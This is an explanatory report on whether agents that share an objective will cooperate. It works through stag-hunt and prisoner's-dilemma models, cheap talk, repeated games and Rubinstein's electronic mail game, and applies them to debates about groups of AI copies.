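# Do Shared Objectives Make Agents Cooperate? The Role of Mutual Belief about Objective Similarity

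## What it means for agents to share an objective

Two agents share an objective when they rank the possible outcomes in the same order. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a state or a computer program. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked whether agents that share an objective will therefore cooperate. They often do, but they can also guard against each other or get nothing done, and people disagree about why.

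There are roughly four answers to whether a shared objective makes agents cooperate. Some say it is enough, because agents who want the same outcome have no reason to deceive or obstruct one another and will find a way to reach it if they are reasonably capable. Others say agents must also believe that they share an objective, since an agent that doubts its partner will protect itself. A third answer is that agents who know they want the same thing can still fail for lack of a joint plan, as when two friends who want to meet go to different cafés. Others think shared objectives matter less than whether agents reason alike or live under enforceable rules.

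### Shared and parallel objectives

In the 1520s and 1530s Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V fought for control of Milan. According to an old joke, Francis said that he and Charles agreed perfectly, because both of them wanted it. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), gives the line as "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". He was arguing against philosophers who treated the universal desire for happiness as a moral law. Kant replied that everyone wants happiness, but each person wants his own, so their wills have no single object and fit together only by accident. It is doubtful that either ruler said anything like this. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2017), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports a search for the origin of a version that credits Charles instead, which found nothing older than an English review of 1853.

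The joke works because it leaves out that each man wants the city for himself. Francis ranks "Francis holds Milan" above "Charles holds Milan", and Charles ranks them the other way round. Their objectives are parallel, meaning that the goals are worded alike but have different beneficiaries. One of Francis's generals, who wants Francis to have Milan, does share the king's objective. The general would say "he should have it" and the king would say "I should have it", but they rank the outcomes identically. Comparing how two agents rank outcomes is therefore a much better test of whether they share an objective than comparing how they describe their goals.

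Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the same distinction for AI systems. Two agents have merely symmetric objectives if each wants a prize that only one of them can win, and identical objectives if they are on a team that wins or loses the prize together. People rarely have identical objectives. Even teammates who badly want to win the match may each care about who scores the winning point. Developers can give several AI agents precisely the same goal much more easily, but they can also make a mistake that is easy to overlook. Two copies of a trading program, each instructed to maximise the profit of its own account, have identical code but only symmetric objectives, as Francis and Charles did.

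### Payoffs, equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents what an agent wants by payoffs, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Payoffs carry more information than a ranking. Two agents might both prefer outcome A to B and B to C, yet only one of them would trade a sure B for an even chance of A or C. The cleanest mathematical version of a shared objective is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff in every outcome and so agree on which gambles are worth taking as well as on the order of the outcomes.

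In games at the opposite extreme, whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. Most interactions fall in between. Game theorists call these mixed-motive games, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an online curriculum, puts virtually all human interactions in this class, including those within families and sports teams. In practice, the line between mixed-motive games and games with a shared objective is blurry. Two self-driving cars on the same road might each gain a little by getting ahead, but a collision would be so bad for both that Hammond and colleagues treat the cars' goals as approximately identical.

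To predict what players will do, game theorists usually start by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example of a game whose equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

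If the partner cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The players' objectives are parallel, since each wants a high payoff for itself.

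This argument holds whatever a player believes about its partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player need only know its own payoffs. Even a player who was certain that its partner would cooperate would do better by defecting. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a bad game for studying trust between agents with similar aims. Studying trust requires a game in which a player who trusts its partner acts differently from one who does not.

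### What agents believe about each other

Game theorists commonly assume that every player knows how every other player values the outcomes, but real agents often have private information about their objectives, so others have to guess them. A belief about objective similarity is an agent's estimate of how closely another agent's objective matches its own. The estimate can be too high or too low, and it can cause harm even where the objectives themselves would not. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that agents whose ultimate goals are almost fully aligned may find themselves in something like a mixed-motive game if they lack information, or if some of them have information that others lack.

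Agents also have beliefs about one another's beliefs, which separates common belief from mutual belief. A group has mutual belief in something when every member believes it, even if they don't realise that the others do. It has common belief when every member believes it, believes that everyone believes it, believes that everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the same distinction for knowledge with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, so the fact becomes common knowledge. The only difference between knowledge and belief that matters here is that a belief can be false, even when a whole group holds it.

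The higher levels of mutual belief can matter. For example, Ann and Ben are in a rowing boat with one oar each, and the boat moves only if both row. Both want to reach the far bank, but neither will row without expecting the other to row.

Ann and Ben each believe, correctly, that the other wants to cross. This is one level of mutual belief. But Ann may think Ben believes she would rather stay put. If so, she expects him not to row, so she doesn't row either.

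At the second level, Ann also believes that Ben believes she wants to cross. But she may still think that Ben believes she doubts that he wants to cross. If Ben did believe this, he would expect her not to row, so he would not row either. Ann works this out and again does not row.

To remove that doubt, Ann needs a third level of belief. She must believe that Ben believes that she believes that he wants to cross. The same difficulty can then arise one level higher, and Ben faces it with Ann too. They have common belief when no level is missing. Neither of them is mistaken at any point about what the other wants.

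People seem to attend to these levels in ordinary life, even if only to the first few. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's dress and says that it was his fault. The guest already knows this, and he can see from her glare that she does. By apologising, he makes sure she knows that he knows it too.

### The stag hunt

The boat example comes from David Hume and has the same structure as the stag hunt, a game named after a passage in Rousseau. In that passage, a group is hunting a deer and each hunter has to stay at his post for the hunt to succeed, but one leaves to chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) argued that philosophers had paid this game too little attention compared with the prisoner's dilemma. In his version, two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag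 alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does.

If one hunter hunts stag, the other gets 4 by joining in and 3 by hunting hare, so neither is tempted to exploit a cooperative partner. But a hunter who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets nothing. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but the risk of hunting stag alone discourages them from attempting it.

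If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, or 4*p* on average. Hunting hare always yields 3. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only if 4*p* is at least 3, which means *p* must be at least 3/4. This is the game's break-even probability, the lowest probability of the partner cooperating at which cooperating is worth the risk. It is high enough that a hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and treats the two choices as equally likely, hunts hare, because the expected yield is 3 from hare and only 2 from stag. As Skyrms put it, rational players can still reach the better equilibrium, but they need "a measure of trust" to do so.

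These hunters do not share an objective by the definition above, even though both like the successful stag hunt best. In two of the outcomes, one hunter gets a hare while the other waits alone for a stag. Each would rather be the one with the hare, so they rank these two outcomes in opposite ways, and the game is a mixed-motive one.

### Adding concern for the partner

To see what happens to the 3/4 if the hunters care about each other, we can add λ times the partner's payoff to each hunter's own payoff. The caring weight λ runs from 0, where the partner's payoff counts for nothing, to 1, where it counts as much as the hunter's own. The table gives the result for one hunter.

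| This hunter | Partner | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Value with caring weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4λ |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 3 | 3λ |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3λ |

The last column rests on two assumptions. The first is that one unit of payoff means the same for both hunters, since otherwise adding their payoffs would make no sense. The prisoner's dilemma needs no such comparison. The second is that each hunter's concern for its partner covers only what the partner gets from the hunt, not any satisfaction the partner takes in the hunter's own success. Otherwise each hunter's total would depend on the other's, which would complicate the calculation.

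If the partner hunts stag, a hunter who joins in rather than taking the hare gains (4 + 4λ) − 3, or 1 + 4λ. If the partner hunts hare, a hunter who goes for the stag loses (3 + 3λ) − 3λ, which is 3 whatever the value of λ. Stag is therefore worth the risk when

*p*(1 + 4λ) ≥ 3(1 − *p*).

Collecting the terms in *p* gives 4*p*(1 + λ) ≥ 3, so the break-even probability is

*p* = 3 / (4(1 + λ)).

The threshold is 0.75 when λ = 0, as before, and falls to 0.5 when λ = 0.5 and 0.375 when λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either option is therefore indifferent between them.

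The fall comes entirely from the case in which the partner hunts stag. A hunter who chases the hare then leaves the partner with nothing, and the more the hunter cares about the partner, the worse that outcome is for the hunter. Caring makes no difference when the partner hunts hare, because the partner gets 3 whatever the hunter does. A hunter who waits for the stag in that case gives up 3 without helping the partner.

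At λ = 1, the hunters fully share an objective. Each values every outcome by the sum of the two payoffs: 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they hunt different animals. The stag hunt is now a common-payoff game, but it still has both of its equilibria. If both are hunting hare, a hunter who switches alone lowers the total from 6 to 3, which is worse for both of them. So two agents with exactly the same objective can each have good reason to stay in the worse equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination.

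Caring about the partner's payoff has a different effect in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 + 3λ by cooperating and 4 by defecting. A player whose partner defects gets 4λ by cooperating and 1 + λ by defecting. In both cases cooperating is better once λ exceeds 1/3, so above that value a player should cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do. In the stag hunt, even a hunter who cares about its partner's payoff as much as its own needs to be 37.5 per cent confident that the partner will hunt stag. Whether a shared objective is enough for cooperation therefore depends a good deal on which game the agents are in.

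The λ in the formula is the hunter's own caring weight, and it determines how confident the hunter must be that its partner will hunt stag. The hunter knows its own λ but has to estimate its partner's. That estimate partly determines how confident it actually is, because a partner with a λ of 1 will hunt stag on much weaker assurances than a partner with a λ of 0.

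## The case that shared objectives are enough

People who think a shared objective is enough often start by asking why companies stop growing. A larger company can usually produce more cheaply because it spreads its fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and at some size it cancels the savings. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that much of this cost comes from people wanting different things. For instance, managers have to monitor employees, and employees spend effort on looking good.

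Dai then imagined a company whose workers are all copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If every copy is trying to do what the chief executive wants, almost all of these costs disappear and the company can grow much bigger. As far as efficiency goes, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy. These copies share an objective in the strict sense, because each wants the chief executive's aims met, whichever copy does the work. If each copy wanted its own department to do well, the copies would have only parallel objectives, and the office politics would presumably return.

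The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "copy clan" for a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. He expected such a group to avoid the inefficiencies of human organisations, whose members never quite agree on a purpose. He also expected it to keep secrets well, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

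Shulman (2010) applied an earlier version of the idea to emulations, which are software models of particular human brains, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Most people would object to being the copy, but emulations that cared more about the group's aims than their own survival would accept it. Shulman called groups of such emulations superorganisms and expected them to outcompete emulations that looked after themselves. In a later talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

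In Shulman's account, copies start with the same motives, which their makers can test exhaustively before copying, but different experiences might later change those motives. His solution was for each copy to agree to be deleted after a limited time, before its values had drifted far.

AI systems that start with different objectives might also be able to adopt a common one. Dai suggested that they could merge their utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. For example, two stag hunters who each care only about their own payoff (λ = 0) could both switch to maximising the sum of the two payoffs (λ = 1). They would first have to agree on how much weight to give each payoff, and each would need some assurance that the other had really switched.

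### Why only information is left

All these proposals rest on the same reasoning. Suppose Ann and Ben share an objective and Ann knows something Ben needs. If she lies, he will probably make a worse choice, and the result will be worse by her own standards. She has no reason to leave the hard work to him unless he is better at it, because an hour of his effort counts the same for her as an hour of her own. She also gains nothing by keeping a tool he could use better. The only difficulty left is that they know different things and telling each other takes time.

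In the discussion below the post, Dai illustrated the first step with a monopolist who wants to know how much each customer values a product. The monopolist can't just ask, because customers would name a low figure to get a low price. So it sets one price for everyone, and some people go without a product they value at more than it costs to make. If buyer and seller had the same values, the seller could ask and the buyer would answer honestly.

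*Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, studies the difficulty that remains. They define a team as a group whose members all receive the same payoff but observe different things and control different actions. Each member follows a rule that gives an action for everything she might observe. Marschak and Radner look for the set of rules with the highest expected payoff. They then value a way of sharing information by how much it raises that payoff, which can be compared with what the sharing costs.

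The stag hunt with λ = 1 illustrates this. As before, the hunters' common payoff is 8 if they catch a stag together, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they split up. Now suppose the stag is in the forest on only half the mornings, two hunters who wait for an absent stag get nothing, and only Ann passes the place where its tracks would show.

| What the hunters do | Stag present | Stag absent | Average |
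|---|---|---|---|
| Both always hunt hare | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both always hunt stag | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Ann follows the tracks, Ben always hunts stag | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Ann tells Ben what she saw and both act on it | 8 | 6 | 7 |

If Ann can't reach Ben, the best they can do is hunt hare every day for an average of 6, so what she knows is worth nothing to them. A message raises the average to 7, so it is worth 1. If delivering it took a walk long enough to lower their average by more than 1, both would prefer that she not send it. Neither of them needs to ask whether she would tell the truth in any of these cases.

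Opinions differ on how large this remaining burden would be for AI systems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that his trouble in large companies had come from the size and complexity of the company's plan, not from wanting different things than the company did. He couldn't easily understand the plan, and explaining it in full to everyone might take too much effort even if they all wanted it to succeed. Dai answered that a company of fully aligned workers could run its divisions almost like separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordinating them would help. Shah came to think that conflicting aims were the bigger problem, though Dai remained somewhat unsure.

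*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies made up of AI systems, is more optimistic. It predicts that millions of copies will share everything they learn, including tacit knowledge, instantly and without loss. In the hunting example, Ann's message would then take no time or effort. The prediction seems too strong as a general claim, because each copy must still use computing time to process what the others send, and most of it will be useless to any particular copy.

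Team theory also assumes that members will follow the best set of rules once someone has worked it out, but hunters with a common payoff can still get stuck hunting hare. So people who think shared objectives are enough need a reason to expect agents to settle on the better equilibrium, and they can point to communication and repeated play.

### Whether talk is enough

Ann could tell Ben that she will hunt stag. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because sending the message doesn't lower her payoff or bind her to hunt stag. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that such a promise can be worthless even when keeping it would make both players better off. The table gives the payoffs in his game, with Ann's first.

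| | Ben cooperates | Ben plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Ann plays safe | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and is better for both players than any other outcome. But cooperating is risky. It yields 9*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, while playing safe yields 7 + *p*. Cooperating is therefore better on average only when *p* is above 7/8.

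Suppose that Ann doesn't trust Ben and has decided to play safe. She gets 8 if he cooperates and 7 if he doesn't, so she will promise to cooperate if that might persuade him to do the same. She would make the same promise if she meant it, so Ben learns nothing from it and should keep any doubts he had.

Aumann's players each care only about their own payoff, and his argument fails if they share an objective. Suppose both want to maximize the sum of the two payoffs. If Ann plays safe, the sum is 8 when Ben cooperates and 14 when he plays safe too, so she now prefers that he play safe and wants to warn him. If she intends to cooperate, the sum is 18 when he cooperates and 8 when he doesn't, so she wants him to know that as well. She gains from saying she will cooperate only if she means it, so Ben can believe her.

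The objectives don't have to match completely for this to work. With a caring weight of λ, if Ann plays safe, she values Ben's cooperating at 8 and his playing safe at 7 + 7λ, so she has no motive to mislead him once λ exceeds 1/7. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, so even at λ = 0 she gains nothing by luring the partner into hunting stag. If she cares about the partner at all, she would rather not.

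Even an honest message from Ann won't change what Ben does if he treats everything she says as noise, and she then has no particular reason to choose her words carefully. Game theory alone doesn't rule this out, even when their payoffs are identical. But it would be strange for people with a common language to behave this way, so it helps to look at what people actually do.

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested this in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). In one of their games, the safe action earned a player 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky action earned 1,000 points if the partner chose it too and nothing otherwise. More points meant a better chance of winning a cash prize. The break-even probability was 0.8, slightly higher than the 0.75 in Skyrms's stag hunt. Participants played many rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In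 some sessions they couldn't communicate. In others, either one or both players in each pair could announce an intended action before both chose.

| Messages before the choice | Pairs in which both took the risky action |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| From one player | 53% |
| From both players | 91% |

These percentages come from the later rounds, when participants had some experience. A likely reason for the gap between one message and two is that a player who sends the only message gets no reply, so she still has to guess whether her partner found it convincing. When both players announce the risky action, each has some evidence of what the other will do.

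The effect is large, especially since the participants were playing only for their own winnings. If they had cared equally about each other's points, a 40 per cent chance of the partner taking the risk would have justified taking it. But the experiment didn't test Aumann's objection. A player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever their partner did, so nobody had anything to gain from a false promise.

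Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton did test it in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), using payoffs that made players who chose the safe action better off if their partners took the risk. Messages helped much less reliably there, as Aumann would have predicted. Talk worked well when players had no reason to mislead each other, and agents with the same objective never have one. Together, the two experiments are therefore decent evidence that shared objectives are enough, at least when the agents can talk first.

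But two-way talk isn't always better than one-way talk. Cooper and colleagues also ran a game with an extra option that paid both players well if both chose it, though either could gain by switching to something else. In that game, messages from one player made the better equilibrium more common, but messages from both did not always reduce coordination failures.

### What repetition adds

Agents who can't talk may still reach the better equilibrium if they meet often enough. Aumann and Sylvain Sorin proved a result of this kind in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989). They define a game as having common interests if one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. This condition is much weaker than identical payoffs. The stag hunt meets it even when the hunters care only about themselves, because 4 each is better for both than any other outcome. The prisoner's dilemma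 doesn't, because a player who defects against a cooperator does better than under mutual cooperation.

In Aumann and Sorin's model, two players play such a game many times. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is following a fixed strategy that depends only on a limited number of past rounds, rather than trying to maximise its payoff. The repeated game then has equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in all of these the players get close to the best payoff.

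In the stag hunt, roughly, Ann can hunt stag for a while even if Ben is hunting hare, because she loses little by doing so in a very long game. Ben begins to suspect that she always hunts stag, in which case his best reply is to hunt stag too. The limit on memory matters because a partner with unlimited memory might punish her forever for a single unexpected move, which could make the experiment too risky to try.

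Using this result to support shared objectives is slightly odd, because the players have a common interest from the start but escape the bad equilibrium through their slight doubt about each other's rationality. The theorem also does not cover equilibria in which players randomise.

Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui needed no such doubt in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (1997), but they made a stronger assumption about payoffs. In their basic model the players have the same payoffs in every outcome, and they take turns, so that each choice stands until that player's next turn. They proved that if the players are patient enough, every equilibrium gives them the best payoff. (An equilibrium here means a pair of plans that remain best for each player from any point in the game onward.)

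The stag hunt with λ = 1 shows why. Let δ be the weight the hunters give to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Suppose Ann is committed to stag and it is Ben's turn, and let *v* be the least that any equilibrium can be worth from such a point. Ben can choose stag, which yields 8 now and puts Ann in the position he was just in. That position is worth at least *v*, to him as well as to her, because they have the same payoffs. So

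*v* ≥ 8 + δ*v*, which gives *v* ≥ 8 / (1 − δ).

They would get this payoff by hunting stag together forever, so once one of them is committed to stag, no equilibrium can give them less.

Now suppose both are hunting hare and it is Ann's turn. If they carry on, they get 6 every round, worth 6 / (1 − δ) in total. If she switches to stag, they get 3 this round and 8 in every round after, worth 3 + 8δ / (1 − δ). Switching is better when δ is above 0.6. She loses 3 once and gains 2 in each later round, so she doesn't need to be very patient.

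When they choose at the same time, Ann has no such assurance. She may switch to stag while Ben, expecting her to hunt hare, hunts hare again, and he may go on expecting that. When they take turns, he sees her commitment before he chooses.

The proof fails if the hunters' payoffs differ even slightly, because Ann's position is then no longer worth the same to her as to Ben. Kiho Yoon showed in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* (2001) that without equivalent payoffs, patient players who take turns can have many equilibria, including poor ones. In the stag hunt, Lagunoff and Matsui's guarantee therefore holds only at λ = 1. Below 1, players may well still reach the better equilibrium, but the theorem no longer rules out the others.

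Both results also need a future long enough to repay a few bad rounds. They say nothing about agents who meet once.

### Doubts about the AI version

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that sharing values would help as much as Shulman thought. He pointed out that cells in a body or workers in a firm share values much more than people in a nation do, which he took as a sign that shared values get harder to maintain as a group grows. He was also not convinced that a mind's values are stored in one place where someone could copy and check them separately from the rest of the mind. If they aren't, copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and detecting this could take a lot of resources. Keeping every copy the same avoids the problem, but identical copies will do many jobs worse than specialists would.

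Dai accepted part of this for emulations. If an employer gives each task to the emulation that is best at it, the staff will end up with different values and will have to coordinate like anyone else. But Dai thought that copies of an AGI could probably specialise and still want the same thing. When Shah pointed out that the argument wouldn't apply to a collection of AI services, each optimised for its own task, Dai agreed and took this as a reason to expect competition to favour a single AGI. The argument depends heavily on whether training an AI system for a task changes its goals, which is an empirical question.

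Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains that Shulman credited to shared values, with fewer drawbacks. He conceded that creatures with the same values coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much". His claim is about how much shared objectives add when good institutions already exist, so it doesn't show that shared objectives would be insufficient without those institutions.

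The AI systems in these scenarios might also not share an objective at all. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, published by the researcher Andrew Critch in 2021, describes a future in which automated companies increasingly trade with each other and gradually stop serving people. In the discussion that followed, Critch endorsed Dai's idea that groups with unified values can outcompete groups with mixed ones, and suggested that the parts of each company devoted to production would cooperate well because they all valued production.

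Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that these companies were competing for profit and influence. Suppose an American and a Chinese company both make widgets. If the American company gives its best techniques to the Chinese one, it will do worse than a rival that sells its techniques, and over time competition will drive out the generous companies. The advantages Dai described come from agents willing to give up profit to help each other, and Christiano saw nothing in Critch's story that would produce such agents.

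In this report's terms, the companies have parallel objectives. Each wants its own production to be high, much as Francis and Charles each wanted Milan for himself. Critch replied that automated companies would negotiate faster and more creatively, so two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. That could happen, but it would be a bargain between parties with different interests, and people with nothing in common often make such bargains.

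## The case that agents must also believe their objectives are shared

If Ann and Ben share an objective, Ann gains nothing by keeping a tool that Ben could use better. But she has a reason to hand it over only if she knows that they share the objective. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised this objection with Dai in the discussion below Ngo's post *distributed vs centralized agents*.

Dai had asked how Ngo would classify a group of AI systems that have no leader but all hold the same values, an outcome Dai thought likely. Ngo replied that sharing values is different from trusting each other, and gave the example of citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. Dai rejected the example, arguing that most citizens are fairly selfish and would like somebody else to take the risk, so they don't really have the same values. By the same values, Dai meant that two AIs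 have the same utility function over states of the whole world and the same prior, which is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it sees any evidence.

Ngo accepted that the citizens were only the closest real example, but thought that even Dai's two AIs could face a "trust bottleneck". Each might be unsure that the other shares its values, and would then prefer, other things equal, to hold resources itself.

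Suppose Ann and Ben each own a tool that the other would use better. With either tool, the owner can produce 2 units of something they both value, and the other person can produce 3. But if the person who receives a tool wants something else, it produces nothing the giver values. If Ann thinks Ben shares her objective with probability *q*, giving him her tool yields 3*q* on average and keeping it yields 2, so she gives it away only if *q* is at least 2/3. If both are less confident than that, they keep their tools and produce 4 units in total instead of 6, even though they want the same thing.

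Ngo said that this sort of doubt recreates the prisoner's dilemma, and in this example it does. Ann thinks it is best to keep her tool whatever Ben does with his, and Ben thinks the same about his own, yet both would be better off if both gave. Researchers more often link trust problems with conflicting interests. For example, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) describes trust, deception and commitment as problems that arise when motives are mixed, in contrast to settings of pure common interest. If Ngo is right, agents with a pure common interest can also have a trust problem if they don't know that their interest is common.

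Ann's decision about the tool depends only on what Ben wants. In that case the requirement of 2/3 seems modest, and two copies of one program could presumably meet it. When her decision also depends on what Ben expects her to do, much smaller doubts can prevent cooperation.

### Mutual fear

A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may think that the other wants to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and may fire first to be safe. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could build on each other between two rational players, turning a small chance of attack into a large one.

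The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) worked through a simple model. Two players each get 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A player who attacks alone gets 0.5, and the victim gets −0.5. Each player also has some probability of attacking for no good reason, perhaps by accident, and both players know both probabilities.

If the probability is 0.2 for each, a player can expect 0.64 from holding back if the other does too, and 0.4 from attacking, so both hold back. If the probability is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Above a probability of 0.5, both are certain to attack, while below it, each player's worry that the other will attack out of fear adds nothing to the original risk.

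Fear doesn't build up gradually in this model because the players can see everything that matters. If neither probability is large enough to justify an attack, both players know it and have nothing further to worry about. Schelling did get a gradual build-up by assuming that people shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation, and that each person's nervousness increases the other's. He also built a model in which a warning system can give false alarms. Each player knows that the other may attack by mistake, which makes each more likely to attack, and this gives both more reason to fear an attack.

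Schelling concluded from the simple model that a player can gain by making itself less able to launch a surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

The political scientist Robert Jervis applied similar reasoning to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Even states that are satisfied with what they have can struggle to reach goals they recognise as common, because nobody can enforce agreements between them and a state that cooperates alone may face disaster. In what Jervis called the spiral model, one state buys weapons to defend itself, and its neighbour can't tell that they are defensive and buys some too. The first state then takes this as proof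 that it was right to worry. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception, and call a conflict that comes from real competition for security a security dilemma.

False alarms and Jervis's spirals both start with a mistake about the other side. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which two careful reasoners fail to cooperate even though neither is mistaken about anything.

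### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's game can be adapted to the stag hunt. Ben thinks there is an even chance that Ann is committed to hare, meaning she will hunt hare whatever he does. If she isn't committed, her computer automatically sends his a message. His computer confirms that the message arrived, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Ann and Ben can each see how many messages their own computer has sent. They then choose stag or hare at the same time.

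If Ann isn't committed, the computers send ten messages on average. By then both hunters know that Ann is willing to hunt stag, both know that they both know it, and so on for several levels. But if they care only about their own payoffs (λ = 0), they still hunt hare. The break-even probability is then 0.75, and the argument starts from the case in which the fewest messages have arrived.

Suppose Ben has received no message. Either Ann is committed to hare, which had probability 0.5, or she isn't and her message got lost, which had probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The chance that she isn't committed is therefore 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, so Ben hunts hare.

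Now suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that Ben received her message is

0.09 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 0.9 / 1.9 ≈ 0.47.

If he didn't receive it, he hunts hare, as the previous paragraph showed. So the chance that he hunts stag is at most 0.47, which is below 0.75, and Ann hunts hare too.

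If Ben has received Ann's message and confirmed it but heard nothing more, he is in the same position. There is a 0.47 chance that she received his confirmation, and if she didn't, she hunts hare, so he hunts hare too. The same reasoning applies after two messages each, then three, and so on, so no finite number of confirmations is enough to make either of them hunt stag.

*Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) gives the induction for a game in which the risky action yields 2 if both players take it and −4 to a player who takes it alone, while the safe action yields 0. The break-even probability is 2/3, and the reasoning is the same. A more reliable network wouldn't help in either game. Even if only one message in a million were lost, a hunter still waiting for a confirmation would find it slightly more likely that her own last message had been lost than that the reply had.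 The 0.47 probability that her message arrived would rise towards 0.5 but never reach it.

The problem starts with doubt about Ann's objective, but it continues after that doubt is gone. After a single message, Ben is certain that Ann isn't committed to hare. He still isn't confident enough that she knows he knows this, or that she is sure of this in turn. Ann and Ben had the same problem in the rowing boat, except that here each doubt has a definite probability.

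The result changes if the hunters share an objective (λ = 1), because the break-even probability is then 0.375. Suppose that Ann hunts stag whenever she isn't committed to hare, and that Ben hunts stag whenever he has received at least one message. If Ben has received nothing, he still thinks it only 9 per cent likely that Ann will hunt stag, so he hunts hare. If he has received a message, he knows she will hunt stag and joins her. Ann hunts stag even without a confirmation, because the 0.47 chance that Ben received the message is above break-even. Neither can do better by changing plans, so this is an equilibrium. When Ann isn't committed to hare, they catch the stag 90 per cent of the time.

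The hunters don't need to care about each other quite this much. A caring weight of 7/12, or about 0.58, is enough with this network, and any weight above 0.5 works if the network is reliable enough.

Always hunting hare is still an equilibrium at λ = 1, since a hunter should not hunt stag if the partner never does. But confidence now spreads from one message count to the next, as doubt did before. Given how many messages a hunter has sent, the partner's count could be either of two numbers, with probabilities 0.47 and 0.53. If the partner would hunt stag at even one of those counts, the hunter should too. So if the hunters are willing to hunt stag after any one number of messages, they should be willing after every other number, except when Ben has received none.

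The λ = 0 result is hard to believe as a description of people, since most would surely hunt stag after a dozen confirmations. They can do so rationally if they doubt that their partner will follow the induction. If Ann thinks it at least 75 per cent likely that Ben will hunt stag after a few confirmations, she should too. The induction holds only if each hunter is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

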